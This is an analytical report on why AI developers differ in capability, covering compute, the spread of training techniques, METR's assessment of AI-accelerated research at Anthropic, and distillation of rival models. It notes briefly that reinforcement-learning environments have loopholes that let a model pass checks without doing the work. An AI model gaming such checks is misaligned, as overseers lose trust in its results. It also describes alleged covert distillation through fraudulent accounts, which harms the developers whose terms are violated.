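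The difference in compute between American and Chinese developers is much larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ten times the compute in a training run corresponds to the increase from 50% to 69%, or to 61% with the slope for large models. Compute therefore explains the Chinese lag much better than it explains the order of the American leaders. Epoch guessed, with little confidence, that the Chinese lag had stayed roughly constant because the difference in total compute had too.

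### Who finds the better techniques?

Training compute and technique are hard to separate partly because developers need computing power to find good techniques. The MIT study's equation includes only the compute used to train the finished model. If a company spends a billion dollars on experiments and discovers a more efficient training method, the benefit counts as the developer's skill.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on compute for research and development, and found that experiments and other research take most of the money. For the two Chinese companies, they used documents published when the companies went public.

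| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI had about $4.5 billion left for everything except final runs, roughly 24 times Zhipu's $190 million. Some of this spending produces training data or goes on models that the company never releases. The shares are also measured in dollars, and experiments often leave chips idle between runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the actual operations. A follower should be able to skip experiments whose results it can learn from the leader. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that expectation but Zhipu's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question.

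A shortage of compute may make smaller companies inventive. Epoch AI points to DeepSeek's GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, and to MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. A company with small training runs can also risk an unusual idea, because it loses less if the run fails. Epoch estimated that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though it called its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

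Epoch nevertheless expects companies with more compute to innovate at least as fast as those with less, because they can test whether ideas work at scale and can pay researchers more. It puts the salaries of early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It adds that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

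That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wealthy company may produce more inventions by employing more good researchers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The original Transformer paper needed only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 35% of its peak speed could do that in under a day and a half.

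Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. A quarter took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run. He concluded that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries.

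The compute needed for these experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy was growing only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of a typical innovation nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median innovation that needs training runs will take $10^{24}$ operations in 2028. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.6 million. Zhipu could afford dozens of experiments at that price.

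But Barnett's totals leave out failed ideas, and often the later work of checking that an idea holds up in a large model. They also exclude closed models and all post-training, where Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to compare recipes for reinforcement learning. Barnett's evidence and Epoch's argument are compatible if coming up with a good idea takes little compute but finding out which of a hundred ideas will work at full scale takes a lot. In that case, smaller companies can contribute important inventions while the largest ones assemble the best recipes.

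### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which suggests that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to the new post-training methods behind reasoning models. It roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

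Epoch illustrated the saving with a hypothetical in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same post-training budget could produce an equally good model from only $20 million of pretraining, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. Tripling post-training also became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. On the original budget, it would add $4 million rather than $400 million.

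A technique worth a tenfold difference in compute can put one company ahead of another, at least until the other adopts it. This may have happened before GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI judged the huge GPT-4.5 to be worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If he is right, Anthropic's lead in programming came from its training methods or data rather than a larger model. But this is only his view of what OpenAI believed, and neither company has published a comparison of its training.

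GPT-5 is weaker evidence against the view that total compute explains the gap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. The final training run was smaller partly because OpenAI was in a hurry, as it was losing customers to competitors. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more high-quality training data.

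The saving was also temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and any further increase would be expensive. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. This fits Amodei's prediction that reinforcement learning would come to favour the companies with the most chips.

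### Large budgets without a lead

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) observed in the second quarter that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars needed for a leading model, and that three of them were getting poor results for their money. It blamed leadership changes and dysfunction at Meta, departures of key staff at xAI, and Google's many existing products. These are one commentator's explanations, but poor results despite such spending are hard to explain by compute alone. The article's assessment of Google now looks outdated, since Gemini 4 Carbon had taken second place on the ECI by November.

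Meta has also improved since then. Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to believe that it would ever build a leading general-purpose model. On 12 October, Meta released its Muse Wonder models, which were built to run personal and professional agents, according to *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026). Meta claimed that they rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Outside rankings give some support for an improvement. Meta shared last place with DeepSeek among the eight developers in Epoch's September data, but in November Tom's Hardware placed it ahead of the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index.

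Meta's recovery suggests that compute and technique both contribute to the gap. In December 2025, Meta was well behind despite having close to a million H100 equivalents, so compute alone was not enough. But few companies could have recovered so quickly without chips on that scale. Compute seems to make it possible for a company to compete, while its methods, data and management determine how well it uses that compute.

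xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, is the stronger case against a compute-only account. Epoch put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. Epoch AI also judged Grok 3 and Grok 4 to be probably inefficient for their size. The MIT study points the other way, since xAI has the highest developer effect among the larger models there. The conflict may come from the estimated compute of closed models, or from the study's exclusion of reasoning models. On the ECI, xAI was still more than five months behind the leader in September 2026.

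By November, xAI's problems had become public. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that in August Musk had renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He had also reportedly shared data showing that the company's AI trailed its competitors'. In November, the company reportedly disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator.

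xAI is still trying to catch up. On 10 November, Musk said that his engineers had finished pretraining Grok 4.8, had rewritten the reinforcement learning software from scratch, and were starting to see test scores rise, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. This was a progress report from the company's owner, not an independent result.

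SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month, which would be about $37 billion over a full year. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic's compute disadvantage from December 2025 may therefore have shrunk a good deal or disappeared.

These rentals make it harder to infer causes by comparing compute and capability. Anthropic was already ahead of xAI when it took over capacity that xAI could not use well. A good model brings in customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips, while a company with a weaker model may earn more by renting its chips out. Someone comparing the two companies at the end of 2026 would find more compute at the one with the better model, but Anthropic's lead would have caused part of that difference.

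## How quickly do techniques spread between developers?

AI developers rarely get training methods from each other by contract. They learn them from papers, from new employees or from using a rival's finished model. Twice since 2022, OpenAI has released a model trained in a new way, and most of its rivals had their own version within months. Some needed longer to match the original, and by then OpenAI had a better model.

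### Human feedback, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, published the full method in March and released ChatGPT on 30 November. The table separately lists each rival's first assistant trained with RLHF and its first model to match GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT used at launch.

| Developer | First assistant trained with RLHF | First public release | First match for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
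| Anthropic | Research model, April 2022 | Claude, 14 March 2023 | Claude, by May 2023 |
| Google | DeepMind's Sparrow, September 2022 | Bard, 21 March 2023 | Gemini Pro, December 2023 |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 18 July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 (roughly) |

The last column relies on different kinds of evidence. Voters on Chatbot Arena ranked Claude above GPT-3.5 in May 2023. Meta's own raters judged Llama 2-Chat about even with ChatGPT, and Google reported that Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks.

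Anthropic released Claude 104 days after ChatGPT came out, but says it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and kept it for safety research. Anthropic's paper on RLHF appeared about five weeks after OpenAI's, too soon for Anthropic to have started from OpenAI's text. Both companies built on an early version of the method that researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had published together in 2017. One of those researchers was Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic.

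So the technique had spread before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT's popularity showed how many people wanted an AI assistant, which gave other companies a reason to release one. Matching ChatGPT didn't let them catch up with OpenAI, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day Anthropic released Claude.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released a preview the same day. Five other developers released reasoning models within six months.

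| Developer | First reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

The first two imitations were already competitive with o1-preview in mathematics. Their developers reported that DeepSeek's preview scored 52.5% on the 2024 AIME and Alibaba's scored 50%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. Both scored lower than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions.

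The finished o1 was harder to match. DeepSeek's R1 did so on the AIME on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI published o1's scores and 46 days after it released the finished model on 5 December 2024. The length of OpenAI's lead therefore depends on whether it is counted from the publication of the scores or the release of the model.

The other companies reached o1's level at different times and on different tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly matched o1 in science but scored only 61.3% on the AIME with a single answer per problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 in both science and the AIME in March 2025, about six months after o1's announcement. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

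Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, compared with a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added little. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4% of the compute used for pretraining, so on these assumptions almost the whole tenfold difference comes from pretraining the underlying models. The difference is evidence that DeepSeek could pretrain a good model with relatively little compute, but it is very weak evidence about the resources needed to copy the reasoning technique.

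Once the technique had spread, capabilities improved across the field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, such a technique counts first as one developer's advantage and later as part of the term that all developers share.

### Proofs in ordinary language, 2025

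A later advance is harder to date because the first developers to achieve it didn't publish their methods. In July 2025, general-purpose models learned to write complete Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, without the formal proof checker that AlphaProof needed. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google announced the same result for Gemini two days later.

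DeepSeek reached gold-medal level on the same problems with DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released on 27 November with open weights and a description of the method. That was 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly the interval between o1's scores and R1. The contest's solutions had been public for four months by then, so DeepSeek's result is somewhat weaker evidence of ability than the results from July. We also don't know whether the three companies used the same technique, so we can only infer from the dates how long DeepSeek needed to reach a similar result.

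### What did rivals learn from o1's release?

Rumours of a breakthrough in reasoning appeared in the press almost ten months before OpenAI released o1, but no rival released a comparable model in that time. Two rivals did so within eleven weeks of o1's release, although OpenAI had explained very little about how it trained the model. It isn't obvious what they gained from the release that they hadn't already gained from the rumours.

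Rival developers could learn about o1 partly by using it. Researchers could set it problems, watch how its answers improved with longer thinking, and find out where it failed. These tests, together with the little that OpenAI had disclosed, ruled out many of the methods that a rival might otherwise have tried.

The release also made rivals willing to spend more. Suppose a reasoning model would cost a company $100 million to develop and be worth $300 million if it worked. If managers give a rumoured method a 20% chance of working, the project's expected value is $60 million and they turn it down. After trying o1, they might raise their estimate to 90%, which makes the expected value $270 million. Their engineers may know no more about the method than before, but they now have the money and chips to look for it.

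Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that many runners broke once one had shown it was possible. It repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the reasoning technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic spent more than 21 of the nearly 24 weeks between that announcement and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on other things, such as larger training runs, safety tests and preparing a product. But a small demonstration is much easier to build than a model that customers will pay for.

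Secrecy therefore seems to work best before a release. A developer with a new method can hold its lead even while journalists write about the project, as long as it keeps the resulting model to itself. The lead starts to shrink when customers can see how good the model is. So a leader may think the race is closer than it is if its employees assume that rivals have understood the rumours.

### AlphaFold 2 and the last ten points

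The clearest case of scientists rebuilding a system from limited information comes from biology. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, won the CASP14 prediction contest in late 2020. A small academic team then built its own program, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 compared the sequences of related proteins, used attention (the Transformer's central mechanism) and predicted the shape in a single trained system. They did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions or DeepMind's training tricks.

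In seven months, RoseTTAFold's developers came close to matching AlphaFold 2. The TM-score measures how well a predicted shape fits the real one. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold's average TM-score was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch read these scores off a graph. It estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, at $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations compared with $3 \times 10^{21}$.

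Whether this counts as fast diffusion depends on what someone needs the program for. The academics got most of the way without DeepMind's details, but RoseTTAFold still fell twice as far short of a perfect score as AlphaFold 2. Between competing companies, that ten-point difference would be the capability gap. The example also favours imitators, because there were known protein structures to train on and the whole project needed only 64 graphics processors for four weeks.

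### Papers, open weights and people

A developer that publishes its method spares its rivals most of the trial and error. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, Meta with Llama 2 and DeepSeek with R1. DeepSeek's release was particularly useful because the paper also described what had failed, including tree search, and because anyone could download the model and study it. Rivals can also train on a released model's outputs, which is faster than rebuilding the technique.

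Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did. They can't take the code, but they remember which ideas worked and which failed. Gossip between researchers at different companies also spreads some of this knowledge.

Each of these channels also brings techniques to the leader. Epoch AI points out that researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller Mistral AI, but others go from universities to the large companies. The leaders also read published papers. DeepSeek's GRPO was available to OpenAI, just as OpenAI's earlier RLHF paper had been available to DeepSeek. The leaders can also test a rival's idea on more chips than the rival has.

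Economists have tried to measure such spillovers in other industries. Epoch cites a paper which found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch still doubts that spillovers are strong enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Market value is a very indirect measure of capability, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

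### Copying or parallel discovery?

Several companies may have been working towards the same idea, with OpenAI arriving first, so similar release dates don't prove that anyone copied. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026), for example, traces a four-year lineage behind o1 and R1 and argues that reasoning in language models predates both.

The history partly supports this. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, after using it to train a small model on mathematics problems. This was seven months before o1, so DeepSeek did not take the algorithm from o1. A speaker in OpenAI's October 2024 talk about o1 said he had joined the company three years earlier to work on reasoning.

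But parallel work alone doesn't easily explain the timing. If the six developers had worked independently and released their models at random times within a two-year period, the chance of all six releases falling within 165 days of each other would be about 0.3%. This somewhat overstates how unlikely the clustering is, because the calculation includes only companies that followed quickly. It also doesn't show what caused the clustering. One possible cause is OpenAI's release. Another is that by 2024 several companies had pretrained models good enough for this kind of training to work. DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement when it tried the method on small models.

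Better evidence would come from several places:

- **Dated internal records.** If DeepSeek moved many researchers and chips to reasoning in the weeks after 12 September 2024, the release probably caused the change. If the project was already at full size that summer, it probably didn't.
- **Arbitrary choices.** Two teams that solve a problem separately will usually differ in details that don't matter. Shared quirks suggest copying, or at least a shared source.
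- **Results too close together to copy.** Google could not have imitated OpenAI's Olympiad result in two days, so the two companies must have developed their systems in parallel, although both drew on the same earlier research.
- **Former employees.** If rivals that hired people from the leader caught up sooner than similar companies that hired nobody, this would point to knowledge moving with staff.

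Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. It scored similarly on the AIME (77.5%) and, like R1, did not use tree search. Neither company had time to copy the other's finished paper. They may have converged because both were responding to o1, because both had read the same research, or because the simple method is what works.

The lag was probably short for two reasons. DeepSeek already had a training algorithm and a strong pretrained model, and o1 showed that it was worth running the training for much longer. This lag is weak evidence of how quickly the next technique will spread, because rivals may not be as well prepared for it.

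### What takes longer to copy

A rival that learns everything about a method on the day of its release still has to train a model. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. If rebuilding the technique takes another two weeks, the rival would be three and a half months behind. If the leader improves by 14 ECI points a year, that delay amounts to about 4 points.

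The delay can be much shorter when the new method only affects post-training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU hours, or a little over eight days on 500 chips. DeepSeek already had the pretrained model it needed, so it could try the method, fix problems and try again within weeks. A company can't do that if it has to pretrain a new model first, or if its reinforcement learning has grown as large as its pretraining. This also supports Amodei's view that reasoning models would be easy to copy only for a time.

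Some know-how doesn't spread along with the general idea. Customers couldn't discover a detail like Khatri and colleagues' precision setting by using the finished model. A large company collects hundreds of such settings. Many work only in combination with others, so an employee who remembers one may not be much help to a new employer.

The practice problems for reinforcement learning are also slow to rebuild. For each kind of task, a developer has to build an environment for the model to act in, write a reliable check, and find the loopholes that let the model pass without doing the work. A paper may describe this process in a paragraph, but a rival still has to carry it out. Beren thought building these problems was the main obstacle to matching Claude Mythos at cyberattacks.

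The results of failed experiments are perhaps the hardest thing for outsiders to learn. If the leader tried a hundred ideas and kept five, a follower can sometimes guess those five from the finished model, but can't tell from it which ideas failed. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments and other research than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn most of what they need from their rivals.

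### AI systems that speed up their developer's research

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought leading developers' use of their own models for research was making a "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" difference. It expected that to change within a few years, but by November there was evidence that it already had at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

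*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports its best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up came from using AI in research. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of these could explain why it had lasted.

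The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the headline figure suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Chan and Huamani add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. Models could be improving more slowly at messier work.

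Anthropic's self-reported figures are far higher. Its *When AI builds itself* states that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls and interviews in which staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

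A twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain in progress can both be true if AI speeds up only some of the work. If a share $p$ of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12}$$

This equals 2 when $p$ is 6/11, or about 55%. The rest might be waiting for experiments to finish, or deciding what to try next. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a controlled experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. The newer polls deserve caution, as did an earlier Anthropic staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

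AI assistance can spread too. Almost everybody can get a speed-up from released tools, since a rival can pay for Claude or use its own models. But according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, and staff reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Nobody outside the company could use these models for research without Anthropic's permission. A company with more chips can also run more copies of its best model, which is another way compute can lead to better techniques.

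Whether the gap grows depends on how fast the leader's rivals are improving. Suppose a leader is 3 ECI points ahead and both companies had been gaining 15 points a year. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will be 18 points ahead after a year. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 3 points and the follower needs half as long to cover it. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher of its own, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

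Public scores are little help here. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear when internal models are included. If that is right, part of Anthropic's lead is in models that no public ranking includes.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. Anthropic has an obvious interest in appearing to hold valuable secrets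 shortly before it sells shares to the public. But if McCandlish means what he wrote, Anthropic expects rivals who knew what was driving its progress to be able to use at least some of it themselves.

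## How much catching up comes from training on a rival's outputs?

In distillation, a rival sends a leader's model many problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival can benefit from the leader's model this way without learning how the leader trained it. If rivals catch up through distillation, a shrinking capability gap doesn't prove that the leader's technique has spread.

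Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers from earlier, finds a training method that raises its model's score from 50 to 70. Birch doesn't know how the method works, but it trains on Alder's answers and goes from 40 to 60. Birch's scores would be the same if it had mastered the method. But when Alder applies the method to a new kind of task, Birch can start work at once only if it understands the method. Otherwise, it has to wait until Alder sells access to the new model.

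### Matching probabilities or imitating answers

In the strict form of distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. At each point in a text, training reduces the loss

$$L_{\text{strict}} = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. AlphaZero's training used the same formula, with the probabilities from its search in the teacher's place.

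In the loose form, the developer has only the text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher's next token was $v^*$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{loose}} = -\log p_S(v^*)$$

Suppose a teacher continues "First, we" with "factorise" 70% of the time, "substitute" 25% and "guess" 5%, while the student's probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The strict loss is 0.87 and is calculated from all three of the teacher's probabilities. The loose loss is 0.69 if the teacher wrote "factorise", 1.20 if it wrote "substitute" and 1.61 if it wrote "guess". Over many samples, the loose loss also averages 0.87, so both forms push the student in the same direction, but the loose form needs far more text to convey the same information.

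A developer can use the strict form of distillation on its own models or on an open-weight one. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a company that copies a closed rival without permission often has only the rival's outputs. The brief adds that the student model's ability then depends partly on how many outputs the company can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

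Most people in the industry use "distillation" in the loose sense. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) defined it as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Epoch AI considers this usage inaccurate but common. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that a model can learn from another model's reasoning, or from its judgements about which answers are better, as well as from its answers.

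Training on another model's outputs is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, that OpenAI sells tools for it, and that the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open model Olmo 3. The dispute is about companies that secretly train on a competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

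DeepSeek has produced the best public evidence on how much ability a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. It trained versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to imitate solutions from its own reasoning model, R1, without applying reinforcement learning to the Qwen models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
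| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored higher on the AIME than o1-preview, which got 44.6%. So a team that had never run reinforcement learning could have beaten the first public reasoning model on this test if it had been given R1's solutions to train on.

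Smaller student models fall further short of R1, and the size of the gap depends on the test. The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH, but only 47% on the science questions of GPQA and 36% on the AIME. It still scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. A high score in competition mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a student has caught up overall.

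Epoch AI used these results to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation saves. The students needed several times less compute than ordinary models with the same score on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch found this difference suspicious and looked for evidence across more tasks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

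These comparisons measure different things, since one is about data and another about parameters. Epoch guesses, with little confidence, that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute but not a tenfold one. If distillation were worth a fourfold increase in compute, it would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold. By the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in their full sample, if the rival scores 50% on MMLU-Pro, a leader with a tenfold advantage would score about 69%, and one with a 2.5-fold advantage about 58%. Distillation would therefore close more than half of the gap without the rival having to discover anything.

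### What Anthropic alleges

The most detailed claims about distillation between competitors come from Anthropic, which says Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of its Claude models on an industrial scale. These are allegations by a competitor, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (prompts and Claude's responses to them) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies of distilling Claude.

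| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
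| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – | – |

The counts cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals. The announced totals can't simply be added together, because some overlap. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, a June letter to two senators put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, which overlaps with the September count. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection.

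Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic also says Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer some customers of its Kimi models, forwarding almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It accuses DeepSeek of something similar. If the allegations are correct, those customers were judging Claude, so users' impressions of Chinese models are less trustworthy. Tests that researchers run on downloaded weights don't have this problem.

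The number of exchanges measures a company's effort rather than its model's improvement. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba made more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best model on the ECI in September. Still, the amounts of data are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Nathan Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

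### Replies and other evidence

The accused companies have said little publicly about the details. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from China's state-run Global Times, according to the newspaper's June article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

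Others have defended the companies. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a common way to compress models and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's development. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said similar charges by American officials had no basis in fact or law. Tian is right that distillation is a common way to compress models, but that doesn't address whether the companies used false accounts or how much they gained.

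Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it has long supported export controls on chips, and a rapid Chinese advance could suggest that the controls don't work. In February it argued that people misread these advances, which it said depend in significant part on abilities taken from American models. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten the chip controls and disrupt distillation, which it says would result in a commanding American lead.

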